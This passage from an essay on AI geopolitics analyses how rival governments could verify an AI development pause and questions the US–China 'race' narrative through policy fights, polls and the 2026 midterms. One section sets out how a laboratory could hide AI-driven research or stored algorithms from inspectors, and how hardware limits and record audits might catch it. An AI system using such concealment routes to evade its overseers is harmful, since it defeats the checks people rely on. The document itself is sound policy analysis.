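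If both governments did come to believe it, they would need a way to check on each other. How reliable the checks must be depends on which game they are in. Suppose inspectors might catch a cheat early enough for the other state to start racing as well. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cheating is worth 90 if it succeeds and 40 if inspectors catch it. Inspectors would have to catch more than 80 per cent of cheats for honesty to be the better choice.

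The assurance game requires much less. Without checks, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 60 per cent likely to do the same. If inspectors catch 80 per cent of cheats in time, that threshold falls to about 9 per cent. Even imperfect verification could therefore make two governments that both fear a disaster much more willing to hold back.

A cap on the size of training runs is the easiest limit to check, because a large run uses many thousands of connected chips for weeks in data centres that are hard to hide.

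AI-driven research is much harder to detect, because the chips that answer customers' questions can also run AI researchers. If OpenAI could run 20 million of them, as Chan and colleagues estimated, secretly switching 1 per cent of that capacity to research would give it 200,000. Even a correct count of the company's chips would not reveal the switch. The AI researchers would also need compute for experiments, which might reveal them, but small experiments look much like a company's ordinary work.

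Ideas are even harder to detect. A laboratory could look for better algorithms during a pause, write them down, and use them all as soon as the pause ended. Inspectors can measure the radiation from uranium, but they would have no comparable way to detect an unused algorithm.

Inspectors would also have to detect cheating quickly. In the earlier example of a self-sustaining loop, software becomes about four times as efficient in the first three months after a company automates its research. A state that cheated undetected for three months while its rival paused could gain that much.

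### Ways of checking

Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training runs in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a full record of how it trained the model. Inspectors could later repeat a small random sample of the run and see whether the results matched. If 1 per cent of the record were false, checking 300 pieces would uncover at least one false piece about 95 per cent of the time.

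This works only if the inspectors know about all the chips, since a developer could leave a hidden data centre out of its records. Inspectors could use a similar method to confirm that the approved model produced a set of answers, which would help enforce a waiting period on new models. But it wouldn't show what the answers were for, such as whether the model wrote a page of code for a bank or for the team building its successor.

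Governments could also build limits into the hardware. One idea is to slow the connections between groups of chips, so that each group can still run a model but the groups can't easily train a large one together. This would do little to limit research done by AI systems, because thousands of them can work on separate groups of chips and exchange short messages.

Somebody probably has to look at the work itself to find out what a model is being used for. Evaluators inside a company could read a sample of the agents' tasks, see which models the researchers were using, and talk to staff. Amodei says they can check at the "nuts and bolts" level whether a company follows the practices it claims to. Protecting whistleblowers would also help, since any sizable secret project needs people who know about it.

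But inspections can go wrong even when a company invites them. Anthropic invited METR in but withheld a few things, and METR found much of the evidence ambiguous. American and Chinese laboratories would be much more reluctant to admit inspectors from the other country, who could take home the algorithms they had come to check.

One possible solution is a computer that both countries have examined and that neither controls alone. It would search a laboratory's records for forbidden work and report only whether it found any. Each side would have to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with the machine and that the laboratory had given it complete records. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described could help the two countries agree on what the machine should look for, but neither has agreed to let the other inspect anything.

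## How talk of a race affects policy and public opinion

Governments are unlikely to let in each other's inspectors while each believes the other is racing to win, and describing AI development as a race with a single winner encourages that belief. The accuracy of this description, its effect on policy and its effect on public opinion are separate questions. It could shape American law even if it is wrong about China or persuades few voters.

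### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and American defence and technology circles took notice at once. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, accepted that talk of a race partly reflected real changes in strategy. They worried that either the talk or the race itself could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely.

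By 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had gone further, in "The Most Dangerous Fiction". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote his conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives the reasoning. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and China doesn't describe AI in these terms. Many of the people in the West who describe it this way profit from doing so, through investments or lighter regulation. On this view, the race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

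The dispute is about whether China's government is trying to build superintelligence first and use it to dominate everyone else, not whether China competes with America in AI.

Chinese policy documents mostly support Ó hÉigeartaigh. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. Its main aims are to spread AI through industry, strengthen the economy and cope with demographic problems. The five-year plan that China released in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government also hasn't tried to concentrate the country's computing power, as a serious state project to build AGI would need to. The article's writer has co-written a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the article isn't an independent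 check on him, but the documents are public.

Chinese companies' statements fit his argument less well. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a step toward superintelligence. Transformer replies that these companies spend far less than American ones. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

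But Chinese companies can't buy enough chips. The Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, against 6.9 million for the United States. A company that wanted to race but couldn't get the chips might spend no more than these companies do, so their spending is weak evidence of what they want.

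Others think China is plainly racing. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. The state-owned Bank of China has announced a trillion yuan of investment in AI, and Beijing has told leading AI specialists to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. Both moves suggest that China considers AI strategically important, though a government that only wanted better factories and weapons might do the same. Beijing could leave a superintelligence project out of its published plans, but a large secret project would use chips that Chinese companies badly need.

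China's present aims may matter less than they seem to, because its laboratories are only months behind and its government could quickly decide to pursue superintelligence if an American company came close to it. Aschenbrenner expected China to "wake up" to AGI like this. The race narrative would then be a forecast rather than a description of the present. The possibility is also a reason for America to slow down, since China would be reacting to American progress.

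Rendall and colleagues fear that talk of a race could push China into one. Chinese military analysts already measure their country's progress against America's and worry about falling behind. Transformer describes a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after the White House published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how talk of a race could help cause one.

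The public evidence shows that China wants to lead in useful AI and make its own chips, but not that its government is trying to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues point out that America hasn't consistently behaved like a country in such a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports.

### The missile gap

Americans have misjudged a rival in this way before. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, American intelligence agencies predicted that it could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Satellite photographs then showed that the Soviet Union was behind. By September 1961 the agencies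 had reduced their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was even smaller. America nevertheless built 1,000 Minuteman missiles over the following years.

Some of the people who raised the alarm stood to gain from it. The Air Force, for example, gave some of the highest estimates of Soviet strength and wanted more missiles. Rendall and colleagues see a similar pattern in AI, where much of the lobbying comes from companies that know more than the public and would benefit from a competitive policy. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) adds that there is evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI in the past.

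The comparison with the missile gap fits badly in other ways. In 1960 both sides wanted missiles, and the argument was about how many the Soviet Union had, which photographs could settle. The argument about AI is partly about what China wants, which photographs can't show. Kennedy claimed that America was behind, but Trump says it is ahead and might lose its lead. Khrushchev exaggerated his country's strength, whereas Chinese officials hardly mention superintelligence. Chinese models really are close to American ones, as anyone can check by running the open-weight versions. Washington is therefore more likely to misjudge China's aims than its capabilities.

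Closing the gap is also harder to define. The Intercept (2019) objected to Sputnik comparisons partly because nobody had defined what beating China would mean.

### Using China as an argument against regulation

American companies have long used China as an argument against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for the AI Action Plan, according to Transformer, citing it as a reason to build data centres faster, have the government buy more AI and let companies train on copyrighted work. People have used the race to argue for both tighter and looser controls on chip exports. An argument used to support such different policies isn't strong evidence for any of them, though it may still be effective.

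Warnings about China have a weaker record of changing AI policy than their reputation in Washington suggests. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer it was an open secret there that you could "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, used money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz to set up a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his objection was that it singled out the largest models whether or not people used them for anything risky. Several of the biggest AI companies had also opposed it. The next year he signed a milder law that requires developers to publish their safety plans. The warning about China may have helped to defeat SB 1047, but Newsom's objection and the companies'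 opposition could easily explain the veto without it.

### The fight over state laws

The longest test of the race argument has been the attempt to override state AI laws with a federal law. In 2025 Republicans tried to include a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in Trump's tax and spending bill. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, as saying that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

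The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Actual opposition was smaller than the count, because Cruz voted to remove it once he had clearly lost. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, did much to defeat it, mainly because she wanted states to be able to protect children and musicians.

Trump tried again that November, when he wanted Congress to put a single national standard into the annual defence bill so that "nobody will ever be able to compete with America". Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025), which favours pre-emption, reports that several Republicans objected that Washington would be taking powers that belong to the states. The House majority leader said the defence bill wasn't the best place for it. So Trump signed an executive order in December directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and making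 states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money.

A president can't repeal state laws, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to act. Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) reports that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said 50 sets of state rules would threaten innovation and "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race". The argument about innovation doesn't depend on competition with China, because complying with 50 sets of rules would be expensive even if America had no rivals. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that pre-empting state laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra taxes from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure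 rests on the group's own assumptions.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise. For three years, states would lose their power over how companies build AI, and in exchange the largest developers would face an independent audit every six months (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). The two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. On 19 November, two weeks after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan announced that she was rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. The new version would also require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, and she may go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

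The administration has had some success outside Congress. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the original law. But Connecticut passed a broad AI law despite the industry's opposition.

Talk of China helped to justify what the White House already wanted to do, but it didn't persuade Congress. Blackburn and the other Republican opponents were tough on China, but they cared more about children's safety or the powers of their states.

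### The order that Trump postponed

The argument had a more visible effect in May 2026, when Trump postponed signing an executive order on reviewing frontier models before their release. He announced the delay hours before the ceremony, telling reporters that America was ahead of China and that he wanted nothing to "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

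The order was voluntary even in draft. One version would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some of the companies preferred about 14, according to Gold and Holmes (2026) in *White House postpones executive order on AI*. The order Trump signed twelve days later allowed up to 30. Concern about China probably helped shorten the period. But Trump didn't say which parts of the draft he disliked, as Taiwan's Central News Agency noted in *川普延後簽署AI行政命令 美中競爭與監管取捨浮現* (2026), and 30 days would also be an obvious compromise between the two sides.

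The administration had mostly left AI companies alone until Anthropic announced Mythos, which made banks and officials worry about the security of their own systems. Talk of the race delayed the order and perhaps weakened it, but fear of hacking was strong enough to get it signed.

### From "AI" to "super intelligence"

On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", or "SI", in their letters, websites and reports. Existing regulations and contracts can keep the old term. Trump had told the United Nations that the word "artificial" makes intelligence fake. The order also gave his science adviser 60 days to write a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

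Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* describes the change from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence" as an attempt to improve AI's public image, which has suffered because people blame AI for higher electricity prices and lost jobs. The order says that today's systems far exceed what scientists imagined when they coined the old term. In The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*, Simon Coghlan, who teaches digital ethics, said the new term exaggerates what AI can do, and the computer scientist Pedro Domingos called it "just marketing".

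The government's broadcaster, VOA, already writes "SI" and has to explain that it means what most people call AI. The larger problem is that a bill in Congress would ban superintelligence in the older sense, AI that far exceeds the best humans. A voter who hears officials call an ordinary chatbot "super intelligence" may think the bill would ban chatbots, or may conclude that superintelligence has been around for years and hasn't hurt anyone. Either mistake would make it harder to win support for a ban, whether or not anyone intended this.

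### What surveys show about racing and slowing down

There is very little experimental evidence on whether talk of an AI race changes people's opinions. A good experiment would ask people about the same policy but mention competition with China to only half of them, chosen at random. Any difference between the two groups' answers would come from the mention of China.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Heinrich and Witko in which telling people about jobs lost to automation increased support for regulation among those who knew more about technology. Framing can therefore affect opinion on AI, but talk of a race may not have the same effect, because a contest between countries is much less personal than a threat to someone's job.

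*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries, in which people judged imaginary sets of AI rules whose features varied at random. On average they preferred rules that put safety before innovation, and this held in every country. They also preferred government rules to private ones, and international rules to national ones. Support for regulation in general was highest in China, Britain and the United States, a group that includes both supposed rivals in the race. But the experiment didn't vary whether people heard about a race, so it can't show how much such talk would change their answers.

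Polls find little public demand for developing AI quickly. In a 2025 Gallup survey of about 3,000 American adults, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and only 9 per cent preferred to develop it as quickly as possible. That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults and found that 64 per cent wanted superhuman AI either delayed until developers had proved it safe or never built, while 5 per cent wanted it as fast as possible. In a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 71 per cent wanted stricter guardrails. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* reports another recent poll in which 79 per cent thought AI safety was more important than having frontier models.

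Politicians and executives had been warning about China for years by then, so the warnings haven't produced a majority in favour of racing. The polls are less informative about what people would accept if slowing down meant losing the lead. Someone can want strict safety rules and also want America to stay ahead. When the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018, they asked whether America should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, and whether it should work with China to avoid an arms race. People tended to agree mildly with both, and their answers to one question were almost unrelated to their answers to the other. The same people may therefore support caution when asked only about safety, and racing when asked only about China.

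### The midterm elections

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate on 3 November 2026. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The poll doesn't show how many wanted AI to slow down, because voters angry about electricity bills and voters who feared superintelligence would give the same answer. The president's party also usually loses seats in midterm elections.

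AI companies and investors had spent heavily on the campaign. Leading the Future, a political fund that OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched in 2025, raised more than $100 million. It opposed policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Such funds can support candidates from either party, and nobody knows how people would have voted without this message, so the Democratic victory doesn't prove that the message failed.

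Roughly 45 measures about data centres were on local ballots around the country, and about 33 that restricted them passed, according to Tom's Hardware figures cited by Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*. Residents were mainly worried about utility bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. The head of the American Edge Project, a group that Meta funds, has blamed a Chinese propaganda campaign for turning Americans against data centres, but residents' worries about bills and noise are a simpler explanation.

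When a town rejects a data centre, the company may build it somewhere else. But if enough towns refuse, companies will take longer to install their chips. Voters could then slow AI down without intending to, and without making it any safer.

The new Congress will probably regulate AI more, but its members still talk about American leadership. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation, which aims to curb AI's dangers without giving up America's lead.

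### Whether self-improvement is a sales pitch

Critics say that talk of self-improvement is marketing. Investors might pay almost anything for a company whose product will soon build better versions of itself, and governments might hesitate to restrict it. The AI Now Institute, which is critical of the technology industry, calls artificial general intelligence (AGI) "the argument to end all arguments". *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that talk of an AGI race justifies enormous investments, such as the $500 billion Stargate data-centre project, and lets private companies shape policy in their favour.

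Some people have profited from such talk. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. Transformer, citing the New Yorker, reports that one official concluded "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Aschenbrenner, soon after publishing his essays, started a hedge fund that reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

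Anthropic's stock listing is a good test of the charge. On 5 November 2026, METR reported that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Anthropic's shares were due to start trading two weeks later, and the company hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Salvaggio presents the two events together and calls the intelligence explosion one of the promises of the AI boom.

Anthropic's August risk report described a smaller speed-up in its public version than in its private one. This is evidence against the charge that Anthropic exaggerates to sell shares, since a company doing that should claim more in public than it believes in private. The evidence isn't decisive, because a modest public figure also made it easier for Anthropic to say that its models hadn't crossed its own safety threshold.

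The share prospectus lists "existential risk to humanity" among the risks of the business. This is weak evidence for or against the claim that the company invented the warning to attract buyers. American companies can be sued for leaving important risks out of a prospectus, so their lawyers tend to include everything. Some investors may even take the warning as a sign of how powerful the product is.

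A company can also profit from a true claim, and METR's unpaid assessment supports this one. Amodei's waiting period would delay Anthropic's own best models, so the aim is probably not only to sell more of them. Still, investors had to take much on trust because so much of METR's evidence was redacted.

Anthropic's share price won't settle whether its models will learn to build their own successors. Investors are also paying for what the company earns from the models it already sells, so the shares could do well even if that never happens.
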